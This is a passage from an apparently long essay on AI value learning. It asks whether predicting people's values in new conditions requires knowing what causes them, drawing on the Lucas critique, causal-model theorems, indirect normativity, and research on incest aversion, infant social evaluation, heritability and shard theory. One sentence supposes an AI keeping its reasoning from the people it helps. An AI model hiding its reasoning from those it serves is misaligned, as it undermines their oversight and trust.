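|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Rivalry | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Habit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The result for the harmless root is strong evidence against toxicity alone, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three theories. To do that, the investigator would have to find out what the villagers say about both roots once the rivals give them up. If most villagers then accept the poisonous root, rivalry alone sustained the taboo. If most still condemn the harmless root, habit sustained it. If they condemn only the poisonous root, either toxicity or rivalry is enough to sustain the taboo, since the earlier test counted against toxicity alone. None of these tests will identify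 a cause that nobody put in the table, though a surprising answer might prompt someone to look for one.

### Forecasts that fail when policy changes

Economists faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when they used large statistical models fitted to past data to compare possible government policies. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that these models could forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies.

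The models had the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *e*ₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *e* is random disturbance and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from past behaviour, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To evaluate a new policy, an economist changed *x* and left *θ* alone. But *θ* summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so changing the policy can change *θ* as well. The 90% in the root example is similar. It looks like a fixed fact about the villagers, but it holds only as long as the conditions that produce it do.

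Lucas noticed that forecasters were already working around the problem by often re-estimating their equations, adjusting them to fit recent errors and rarely using data from before 1947. This kept their short-term forecasts accurate while *θ* drifted, but it didn't help them predict how *θ* would change under a policy that nobody had tried.

In one of his examples, a consumer learns that her income will permanently rise by a fixed amount, and she immediately starts spending more. An equation fitted to her past behavior, when many increases in her income were temporary, would predict that her spending would rise only gradually. That forecast eventually becomes accurate, but if the extra income keeps growing, the forecast generally stays wrong indefinitely.

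The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit affects firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms expect any credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. In Lucas's simplified model, the effect of switching on the credit is proportional to

1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*),

where *r* is the cost of capital, *δ* is the rate at which equipment wears out, *p* is the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and *q* is the chance that one starts if there isn't one now. He took *r* as 0.14 and *δ* as 0.15. If firms expect the credit to be permanent and had not expected it to start, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, which gives 0.29. If a credit lasts one year and returns after five years on average, *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.2, which gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought a more realistic treatment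 of delays would probably narrow this gap somewhat.

A pattern can also break because somebody relies on it. Inflation often accompanies higher output, and Lucas argued that this happens because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. If a government kept inflation high to raise output, the policy would stop working once sellers came to expect the inflation.

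Keynesian economists later questioned how much this kind of mistake contributed to the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, so the size of the effect needs checking in each case. Lucas accepted that his argument matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts. Past judgements are probably also a good guide to small changes, such as whether the villagers would object if the root were fried instead of boiled. The argument from causes is much stronger for the large changes that writers on extrapolation care about.

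Lucas thought an economist could still make such forecasts by estimating how *θ* itself responds to policy, using past changes that people had understood. But he thought people's responses become predictable only if they and the forecaster have a similar view of what is happening, so policymakers who want to forecast those responses must share their plans with citizens. Yudkowsky's AI of 2004 might make its own task harder by keeping its reasoning from the people it helped, because it would then have to predict the villagers' guesses about why their world was changing.

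### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something close to the claim that predicting values in new conditions requires a causal model. Their agent makes a decision in an environment whose variables influence one another, and its score depends on the decision and some of those variables. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a particular value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

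Suppose the agent's regret never exceeds a small number *δ*, whichever variables change and however those changes are randomly mixed. Then, for almost all such tasks, an observer who knew only what the agent decides after each change could reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. When *δ* is small, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to it. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can choose well after any of these changes.

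The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a caterer can serve either the root or yams. She gains a point if she serves the root to a guest who accepts it, loses a point if the guest condemns it, and scores nothing for yams. An observer tells her that the root is now harmless, but that with probability *m* an elder will order the guest to condemn it. If a fraction *a* of guests would otherwise accept it, serving the root is worth

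(1 − *m*)(2*a* − 1) − *m*.

Suppose she switches to yams when *m* passes 4/9. At that point the root must be worth zero, so 2*a* − 1 = (4/9) ÷ (5/9) = 0.8, and *a* is 0.9. The observer has learned how guests respond to a harmless root just by watching what the caterer serves. Richens and Everitt show that an observer can learn the whole causal structure from enough questions like this, including links between variables that the agent never observes.

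Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. She can't experiment on them first, so to keep making good decisions she must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its score. Some change must alter the best decision, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing much. The agent must handle changes to every variable, and it must know which change has occurred. An agent that handled unannounced changes would need at least as much knowledge. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a cause that affects how much an outcome varies but never its average.

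Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports, similarly, that an agent that can achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment must have learned roughly what its actions lead to. Cifuentes (2026) showed in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that this still holds if the agent acts partly at random and sees only part of its surroundings. Together with the 2024 theorem, the result about goals implies that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. So an AI might be able to run any errand in the village as it is without knowing what the villagers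 would say about a harmless root.

An AI that predicts people's judgements fits the setting of the 2024 theorem fairly well. Its decision is the prediction, its score is the accuracy, and the variables are whatever influences the judgements. If its predictions stayed accurate after every possible change, it must have learned what causes the judgements. But the theorem assumes this accuracy and doesn't show how to achieve it. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data cannot identify. They also cite an earlier theorem that observation alone is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. An AI that had seen only the old root would lack the data to identify the causes.

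An extrapolation procedure may not need such a complete model, because it only has to handle certain changes, such as people knowing more or having longer to think. A procedure that starts from living people could answer correctly without finding out about an outbreak of poisoning four generations ago, as long as it captured the outbreak's lasting effects on their minds and customs.

Human values also fit the setting badly in some ways. Richens and Everitt set aside changes that introduce new variables, but learning often introduces them. A villager who first hears about microbes can start caring about something that had no place in her earlier judgements. Also, nobody can check a prediction about what the villagers would think after another five hundred years against what they actually say, as one could with a prediction about the harmless root.

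### Advice to Archimedes

In *Archimedes's Chronophone*, Yudkowsky imagines a telephone to Archimedes that transmits the speaker's way of thinking instead of the words. If you tell Archimedes that women should have the vote, you are repeating what your own culture considers wise, so he hears what his culture considers wise, which is that Syracuse should install a virtuous tyrant. If you say that the Earth goes round the Sun, he hears that the Sun goes round the Earth. A careful philosophical case for equality doesn't work either. You built it to reach a conclusion you already held, so he hears an equally careful case for giving special privileges to wealthy male landowners.

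But people did come to oppose slavery, and the first to do so can't have changed their minds by looking for persuasive arguments against it, because anyone who wants such arguments already opposes it. Yudkowsky suggests telling Archimedes your doubts about something your culture takes for granted. If those doubts are real, he will hear equally deep doubts about something his culture takes for granted.

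The story makes a good case for modelling how people think. An AI that had learned only the verdicts of ancient Syracuse would predict approval of slavery in any future. To predict that Syracusans might change their minds, it would need to know something about how they do so. Even a correct model of their thinking may not be enough because, by Yudkowsky's rule, "to get nonobvious output, you need nonobvious input". A perfect copy of a Syracusan might approve of slavery for centuries if it never encountered a reason to doubt it.

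Readers of the essay also wondered what counts as the same way of thinking. One proposed arguing for space exploration, hoping that Archimedes would hear an argument for exploring by sea. Another pointed out that the device might translate exploration more abstractly, into whatever had brought the Greeks centuries of success, such as philosophy. Extrapolation raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which parts of a person's mind to carry into the new conditions unchanged. For example, a villager's distrust of the people over the hill could be part of how she judges food, or a belief she would drop if she got to know them.

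### Running a mind that nobody understands

The best reply to the argument from causes is that a process can work without anyone understanding it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a goal for an AI that relies on this. He wanted to make precise what Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", which means specifying how to find the right values instead of listing them. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a later blog post, the designers write down a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which it can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the brain comes up with. Designers can define this goal without being able to compute it, just as we can define the number of primes below a huge number without knowing what it is. Christiano didn't think this solved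 the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

Suppose somebody makes a perfect copy of a villager's brain, tells the copy that the root is now harmless, and asks whether people may eat it. If rivalry sustains the villager's aversion, it will also sustain the copy's, so the copy will still say no, even if nobody has ever suspected rivalry. So predicting values in new conditions doesn't require a theory of their causes that somebody understands. The claim that it requires a model of the causes is much more plausible if a working copy counts as a model.

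This doesn't show that outputs are enough. A program trained to imitate the villager's past answers could still have learned the wrong rule. The copy is better because it responds to new conditions as she would, but its makers can't establish that from her old answers. They need another reason to trust it, such as knowing how neurons work and having copied all of hers accurately. That is also knowledge of causes, although a physiologist might have it without knowing anything about taboos.

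The makers also have to know where the causes are. If gossip and scolding keep the taboo going, one brain thinking alone for centuries may gradually lose it, while a copy of the whole village would not. Running even one brain for that long may take more computing power than anyone has. If so, the AI would have to predict the brain's conclusions with a simpler method. Any simpler method leaves things out, and it is hard to see how the AI could choose what to leave out without some idea of which causes matter.

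Wei Dai, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, raises the further problem that people find it hard to test or fix something they don't understand. He discusses AIs that must settle open questions in philosophy, including moral philosophy. Builders could try to answer the questions themselves beforehand, but they would have to anticipate every question the AI might ever face. A *black-box* design instead uses the minds of human philosophers, without its builders understanding what doing philosophy involves. A *white-box* design requires its builders to understand this well enough to write it as an algorithm.

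Wei Dai thinks black-box designs may need superhuman abilities before they can produce any useful philosophy, and testing them would then be dangerous. Builders could make a white-box design more powerful in small steps, checking at each step that its philosophy had improved. He thinks the white-box approach may be the most promising because there is no strong evidence that humans can't work out what doing philosophy is. Few people have tried. But he isn't optimistic, because he sees no progress and no clear hints about how to proceed.

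One commenter on Wei Dai's post replied that a black box made of people contains nothing new or dangerous, and that builders could safely check whether the AI evaluates simpler boxes correctly. This seems right about errors in the AI, but less reassuring about people who go wrong only after centuries in a strange environment. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a white box without first understanding human values. Philosophers try to avoid Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, because it seems wrong to them, not because it breaks a rule of logic. The commenter suggested finding out which learning mechanisms people have and what each one evolved to do, then building similar mechanisms into the AI. Discovering hidden processes would then come before extrapolation and make it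 possible.

### Containing, predicting and identifying

A procedure *contains* a process if the process, or a working copy of it, runs inside the procedure. It *predicts with* the process if it uses information about the process to work out what people would judge in new conditions. It *identifies* the process if it can distinguish the process from the alternatives and report, for example, that rivalry rather than toxicity sustains the taboo.

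A procedure can do one of these without the others. The copied brain contains the rivalry, but neither the copy nor its makers may be able to identify it. A system can also predict something without helping people understand it. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, which other researchers found had not improved their understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Their theorem shows that a robust enough agent has the information in a causal model, and that somebody could extract it by asking the right questions. The 90% figure was already implicit in the caterer's choices, but nobody else knew it until the observer varied *m*.

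The requirements for extrapolation depend on how it is supposed to improve people. If the improvement is something that could happen to a person, such as hearing a fact or having another year to think, an accurate copy of the person is enough. The copy can be given the fact or the extra year and then asked what it thinks. A good predictive model would also work, and might take much less computation.

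But some improvements refer to the processes that produce values. An AI can't work out what Fred would want with less hatred until it has found the hatred. Similarly, if the villagers' extrapolated selves should know where their values came from, somebody has to discover this first. Full-information accounts such as Railton's include a person's history, so they require finding the sources of that person's values wherever this history would change the advice.

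A good enough copy of the village would make the causes much easier to identify. An investigator could put the copy through every column of the table, restoring it to its original state each time. She could also test whether the order in which people learn facts affects their conclusions. But if switching off one group of neurons ended a villager's aversion to the root, she would know only that those neurons mattered, not whether they carried spite towards the rivals or loyalty to the villager's own people.

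## Evolved and developmental sources of value

Scientists who study the causes of moral judgements cannot copy a village and rerun it, so they have mostly relied on naturally occurring differences, such as who grew up with whom. One of their most detailed cases is sibling incest. Most people condemn it, and some still do after they run out of reasons, as happened with the story of Julie and Mark.

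In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck suggested that children who live closely together develop a lasting sexual aversion to each other, and that moral disapproval of incest grows out of this aversion. Natural selection would favour an aversion to close relatives because they often carry the same harmful genes, and a child who inherits the same one from both parents may be unhealthy. But people can't see genes, so the aversion would have to depend on some visible sign of kinship. Living together in childhood was presumably a good sign for most of human history, when parents kept their children near them.

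### Growing up with a brother or sister

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, tested this idea on 186 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were. The acts ranged from speeding and smoking marijuana to rape and killing a spouse, and included sex and marriage between a brother and sister. The students also reported how long they had lived with each of their siblings. Because the acts involved other people, the students didn't have to reveal their own desires.

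Among the 112 students with a sibling of the opposite sex, the correlation between years spent living together and how wrong they ranked sibling incest was 0.29. It was higher for men with sisters (0.40) than for women with brothers (0.23). On average, students who had lived with an opposite-sex sibling ranked sibling incest about two places higher than those who had one but never lived with them.

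Many other things could produce a correlation like this, and Lieberman and colleagues checked several of them.

| Possible alternative | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People sense genetic relatedness in some other way | Correlate relatedness with wrongness, allowing for years together | Falls from 0.18 to −0.07 |
| Strict parents pass on their views | Correlate parents' sexual attitudes with wrongness, allowing for years together | Falls from 0.15 to 0.11, not significant |
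| Stable, traditional families produce stricter children | Correlate years with *same-sex* siblings with wrongness | 0.01 |

The test with same-sex siblings is especially good because a divorce can separate a boy from his brother as easily as from his sister. If family stability were the real cause, years with a brother should have mattered too. A sibling's sex is also random, so the comparison partly resembles a randomized experiment.

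Thirteen students had only step or adoptive siblings of the opposite sex. Among them the correlation was 0.61, even though they knew these siblings weren't blood relatives. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, but a belief about kinship can't easily explain a positive correlation among students who didn't hold that belief. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the process is not conscious and is largely unaffected by what people believe. This is indirect evidence that the students didn't know about it. Still, someone explaining why incest is wrong would be far more likely to mention birth defects than how long she lived with her brother.

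The effect is also modest, with years together accounting for about 11% of the variation in the rankings. Students who had never lived with their sibling still placed sibling incest near the middle of the list, so something other than living together made them condemn it.

### A mother with a new baby

Of two siblings, only the older can see their mother caring for the other as a newborn. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind treats this as its best evidence of kinship and relies on years of living together only when it is missing. In their model, the mind combines the two cues into a single estimate of how closely related someone is. This estimate affects both how much we help that person and how much the idea of sex with them disgusts us.

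The model predicts that years together should matter to people who never had the chance to see their mother with the baby, and little or not at all to those who did. Over 600 people took part in the tests, and the table shows the correlations with years together.

| What the person reported | Did not see mother with the newborn | Saw mother with the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling (favours, willingness to donate a kidney) | 0.41 | 0.05 or less |
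| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| The same disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Lieberman and colleagues argue that this pattern is evidence of a hidden variable. Helping a sibling and feeling disgust at incest are very different responses, yet the same cues affect them in the same way. If each cue acted directly on each response, their effects should add up. But years of living together stop mattering once the stronger cue, seeing one's mother with the baby, is present. This suggests that something combines the cues before they affect either response. Judging from the graphs, 14 to 18 years of living together seem to have about the same effect as the stronger cue.

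This is a good example of inferring a process from its outputs, but the evidence for the moral judgement is weaker than the table suggests. The figure of −0.01 comes from only 27 people, so the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. The difference between the two groups was also not clearly significant for this measure. The people who made the moral judgements are almost certainly the 2003 students, since they match them in number, sex and average age and did the same ranking task. The 2007 paper therefore adds new evidence about helping and disgust, but probably not about morality.

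The researchers also did not check whether the children had seen their mother with the baby. They assumed this of anyone who had lived with the sibling from birth and was certain that they had the same mother. Beliefs about kinship mattered more in some cases than in others. Men who knew that an older sister was a step or adoptive sister still felt more disgust the longer they had lived with her. But beliefs about kinship were better than years of living together at predicting how much younger siblings said they helped older ones.

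### Doubts about the aversion

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the test for helping in six samples, including students in California, Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina, and villagers on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The results again supported the two cues. Seeing one's *father* with a newborn made no difference, perhaps because it was a less reliable sign of kinship. This is encouraging, though Lieberman was a co-author, and one of the Californian samples is so close to the 2007 one in size and age that the two may overlap.

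The evidence about incest itself is more mixed. Sznycer and colleagues describe a Belgian study that measured women's facial muscle activity while they imagined sexual acts with a brother, and found more signs of disgust in those who had lived longer with an older brother. But in the small study reported in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, living with an opposite-sex sibling did not have the expected effect. In a large population sample, *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that people's choices about which incestuous pairing to avoid closely follow the genetic costs. The paper adds that this finding doesn't reveal the mechanism, which might work partly through cultural norms.

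Much of the older evidence for Westermarck's hypothesis came from unusual customs. Some Taiwanese families adopted a young girl and raised her as a future bride for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf examined over 14,000 marriages and found that these couples were about two and a half times as likely to divorce as couples who first met at their wedding. The couples who met at their wedding also had 25% more children. In Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in peer groups, members of the same group rarely married each other.

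In *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) object that marriage records are a poor measure of desire. A Taiwanese bride raised by her husband's parents might resent him because they had treated her worse than him, and such marriages also had lower status. Shor and Simchai interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups and found that attraction to peers was common and aversion rare. They suggest that people in small, close-knit groups avoid affairs because an affair could upset the whole group.

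They also separate two of Westermarck's claims, that growing up together causes sexual aversion and that this aversion causes societies to forbid incest. The first could be true even if the second is false. The correlation from 2003 is evidence about why some people condemn incest more strongly than others, but not much evidence about how the prohibition began.

Even the aversion may differ from what Westermarck described. *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior* reports that siblings who had lived apart for more than a year in early childhood were more likely to have attempted or had intercourse, but not more likely to have engaged in milder sexual activity. Early closeness might therefore prevent acts that could lead to pregnancy without removing sexual interest. The timing is uncertain too. The kibbutz researcher Joseph Shepher concluded that the first six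 years matter, partly because eight of the 14 couples he found who had married within their peer group had joined the same group after age six. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* notes that 12 of the 14 couples had joined after age three, so the marriages could equally support a limit of three years.

Living together in childhood probably does affect how people feel about siblings. The claim that it also affects their moral judgements is plausible but rests on much less evidence. A more capable investigator could improve on this quite easily if she had the childhood histories of 27,000 people instead of 27. She could then measure the doubtful correlation to within about 0.01 and compare adoptions at every age. Westermarck's evolutionary reasoning suggested looking at who shared a house with whom, which a complete list of everyone's opinions about incest would not have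 done.

### Helpers on a hill

A process can also seem well established and then fail a larger test. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies who saw the same movements with an object that had no eyes and didn't seem to be trying to climb showed no such preference. This looked like evidence that people start to evaluate others socially before they can talk, and perhaps before anybody has taught them to.

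If the babies had chosen at random, at least 26 of the 28 would have chosen the helper in fewer than one in 600,000 experiments. The result was therefore very unlikely to be luck, but something other than the helping might have attracted them. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the other character had pushed it down, babies preferred that character. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes didn't look up the hill in the new version, which made it less clear that the climber wanted to reach the top.

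Researchers in 37 laboratories then ran the experiment together, following a plan they had published in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 567 babies across all conditions. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper, about what we'd expect from chance.

Babies may still prefer helpers despite this result. The new study used videos instead of a live show, and babies may respond less to a screen. The preference might also be weaker than it first seemed, or appear later. But anyone who designed an AI in 2008 assuming that humans are born preferring helpers would have been relying on 28 babies and a few follow-up groups. An AI that learns about human nature from published studies has the same problem, since it has to predict which findings later tests will confirm.

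### What twins can show

Twin studies use much larger samples, and they don't require the researcher to guess a mechanism. Identical twins have almost all their genes in common, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that genes account for a share *h*² of the variation in an attitude, and that everything else twins have in common, such as their parents and home, accounts for a share *c*². If this common environment makes both kinds of twins equally alike, the correlations between twins should be

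*r*(identical) = *h*² + *c*² and *r*(fraternal) = ½*h*² + *c*².

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives *h*², the *heritability*. Correlations of 0.65 and 0.435, for example, give a heritability of 0.43, leaving 0.22 for the common environment and 0.35 for measurement error and experiences that twins don't share. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) found this division in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, using American twins' opinions on 28 political and social issues.

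The calculation attributes some of the environment's influence to genes if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their attitudes. But we would learn little about how genes affect attitudes even from a perfect estimate of heritability. Suppose a gene makes the forbidden root taste bitter to some villagers, who then find the root easier to condemn. Condemning it would be partly heritable, though the gene has nothing to do with morality and the taboo may depend on rivalry or poison.

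It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a trait with low heritability did not evolve. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, so a trait that genes give to everyone can have a heritability of almost zero. For example, nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness. Kin detection would probably be similar. If twin sisters both live with their brother for 18 years, those years will affect them similarly whether or not they are identical. A twin study would attribute this similarity to the shared environment, even though the mechanism that responds to living together evolved.

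In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017) tested a theory that moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty come from innate, evolved parts of the mind. They reasoned that these concerns should then be at least partly heritable, but found little evidence that they were. Zakharin and Bates (2023) used a different statistical model in *Testing heritability of moral foundations* and reported strong heritability. Resolving this disagreement would help explain why people differ, but low heritability wouldn't refute the claim that everyone has the same evolved machinery.

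### Mammals, brains and evolution as starting points

Some writers on AI want to use findings like these to teach machines what people value. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into the values we have as mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They suggest that an AI learning values from behaviour should start with the drives that mammals share, so that it needs fewer examples and makes fewer dangerous mistakes as it learns.

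Sarma and Hay take their list of these drives from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems, partly by electrically stimulating animals' brains. He called them seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They hope that an AI with this starting point could identify the wants behind people's demands. In their example, one friend wants to eat Indian food and another wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both.

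This is a sensible way to narrow down the possibilities, and it supplies some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for. An AI that expects mammals to care for their young is unlikely to conclude that parents feed their children by mistake. But the seven systems are broad enough to fit competing explanations of the same value. Care and rage, for example, could support either the poison or the rivalry explanation of the root taboo. Panksepp also didn't include disgust among his basic emotional systems, so an AI that started with his list would have no obvious way to classify the disgust that kin detection is supposed to control.

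In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala bases a definition of human values on reinforcement learning, where a *reward* is an immediate signal that something is good or bad and a *value* is a learned estimate of the rewards that a situation will lead to. He proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value estimates through positive or negative feelings that depend on the context. Evolution can supply the rewards without supplying the values. For example, a child isn't born valuing money, but comes to feel good about it after learning what it can buy.

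An investigator can use Sotala's definition to decide which present mechanism to look for. But it may not be possible to work out where a value estimate, such as the figure for how much a man hates pain, came from by looking at the estimate alone. Suppose a child's estimate of the root starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new experience. If her parents scold her three times, and each scolding counts as −8, her estimate goes to −4, then −6, then −7. Another child is never scolded but eats the root once and falls ill, which counts as −14, so his estimate goes straight to −7. The two estimates are now identical despite their different histories. The children would probably also remember different things, and the context in Sotala's definition can include those memories, but people often forget their early lessons while keeping the feelings.

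Roger Dearnaley would define human values more directly by their evolutionary origin. He proposes telling a future AI that "human values" means people's evolved preferences about how things turn out, including the moral intuitions that let them live in groups. The AI would then work out the details by completing the science of evolutionary psychology. He considers this a clearer research task than settling moral philosophy, and the approach includes an account of how values can go wrong. For example, a love of sugar and fat served our ancestors well but harms people who can buy as much of both as they like.

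He admits that the field is nowhere near ready, and that it is much easier to invent evolutionary stories than to test them. He also thinks evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes. They make it clear that killing everyone is bad, but not how to balance individual freedom against the needs of the group. When an evolved preference no longer suits modern life, he falls back on something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, so the proposal still needs an extrapolation procedure for many difficult cases.

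Evolution also favoured preferences that many people wouldn't want an AI to serve, such as loyalty to one's own group at the expense of outsiders. Dearnaley replies that the ability to reflect on our instincts and overrule them is an adaptation too. That may be true, but this ability doesn't determine which instincts we should overrule, and people could also use it to find better arguments for hating a rival group. There is also disagreement about whether an evolutionary origin counts for or against a value.

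### How much the genome specifies

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), suggests that all of this gives evolution too much credit. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's cortex starts out more or less blank, and that the genome supplies ways of learning and some simple rewards, such as pleasure at the taste of sugar. A baby who happens to drink juice gets this reward and becomes more likely to do whatever led to it. After many such events she has a *shard*, a set of learned tendencies that become active when juice is around and steer her towards it. On this view, people's values are collections of shards and depend heavily on what happened to them.

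Turner gives a reason for this in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Each brain learns its own concepts, and nobody can predict before birth where it will store them. So although the genome can connect a taste receptor to a reward, it can't easily connect a reward to "my family is safe".

Kin detection is a useful test because Lieberman and colleagues argue that part of it is built in. They point out that a child couldn't learn from experience which signs of kinship are reliable, because to check them she would already have to know who her relatives were, so the signs must be part of the mechanism's evolved design. This is a strong argument if the mechanism exists, since the child isn't rewarded or punished for how accurately she guesses a stranger's genes.

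But the findings also fit Turner's argument in one respect. If the genome can't refer to the idea of a sister, it would have to rely on something cruder, such as the familiarity of a face seen for years. That would explain why men can feel disgust about a stepsister they know is unrelated. Shard theory has more trouble explaining the effect of seeing one's mother with a baby. The mechanism has to recognise the mother, notice that she is caring for a newborn, and remember for decades which baby it was, which seems like too much for a simple reward signal.

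A defender could say that children learn all this for other reasons and that the aversion is a by-product. Perhaps people lose sexual interest in anyone very familiar. That wouldn't explain why spending those same years together also makes people more willing to donate a kidney, but attachment might. *Incest, incest avoidance, and attachment* defends a version of Westermarck's idea based on the attachment between primates who care for each other, which would require less specialized machinery than estimating kinship.

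Several kinds of evidence could help decide between these views. If a value appears in children who had no chance to learn it, the genome probably specifies more than simple rewards. If it appears only after particular rewards, and changes when those rewards change, that supports shard theory. Researchers could also train artificial agents in an environment that resembles family life, giving them only simple rewards and a general ability to learn. If the agents developed the whole pattern in the 2007 table, including the disappearing effect of years together, there would be less reason to think that evolution built a special mechanism. The answer would also affect what an extrapolating AI should study. If most of our values come from a common evolved design, the AI could learn a lot about one villager by studying others, but if shard theory is right, it would have to know much more about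 her own childhood.

### Evidence that no investigator can recover

Some of these questions are easier to answer in animals. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* describes an experiment in which researchers moved pups between families, then paired the grown females with males who were related or unrelated, and familiar or unfamiliar. This design separates the effects of kinship from those of upbringing, which the Californian surveys couldn't do. *Multiple mechanisms for inbreeding avoidance used simultaneously in a wild ape* found that wild gorillas avoid mating with animals they grew up around, but found no sign that they judge kinship by resemblance. Such results make it more likely that humans have a similar mechanism, but they can't show how it affects moral judgements, because as far as we know gorillas have no moral rules about incest.

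Researchers may not swap human babies between families to see whom they later desire, but they can run milder experiments. In *An experimental test of the Westermarck effect*, people rated the attractiveness of faces that researchers had altered to resemble their siblings. Women found these faces less attractive than average faces, and men found them more attractive. But altering a photograph is a much smaller change than raising someone in a different family, so the results may be of little help in explaining how sexual aversion to siblings develops.

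Other evidence no longer exists. Lieberman and colleagues assumed that living together was a good sign of kinship among our ancestors, and they admit that nobody can check this directly. They could show only that it still is one in their own sample, where years of living together and relatedness had a correlation of 0.71. Fossils and ancient DNA can show who was buried near whom, but probably not how many years two children lived together. Much of the evidence about modern childhoods is lost too. A student can usually say when her brother moved out, but not how often she watched her mother feed him, and her mother may not remember either.

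A more capable investigator could recover some of this from old photographs, medical records and the genes of living people. It could also estimate what is missing by simulating many possible pasts, though several of them might lead to the same present. It might also simulate children to run experiments that nobody may carry out on real ones. But if the simulation were detailed enough to show how the children came to value what they do, they might be able to suffer, and separating them from their families would then be wrong for much the same reason as separating real children from theirs.

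## Cultural sources of value and moral change

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad et al., 2019) describes how the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church kept widening its ban on marrying relatives until, early in the second millennium, it covered sixth cousins. Growing up together can't explain that ban, since most sixth cousins never meet. The danger of harmful genes can't explain it either, because relatedness is only 1/8,192 for sixth cousins, compared with 1/8 for first cousins. Christians had to learn from other people that such marriages were wrong, and they could learn this without finding out who had decided it or why.

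### Learning what to want

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes an account of how culture gives people new things to want. It focuses on what people want for its own sake. Some of these wants are innate, such as the desire for food, and people acquire others by conditioned reinforcement or imitation.

In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something that already was. In one experiment, rats saw a visual cue before they got sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick, which normally puts rats off a food. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly just to see the cue, so they had apparently come to want the cue itself. Rigoli and Lennon add that people can learn this way from what happens to others, including characters in stories.

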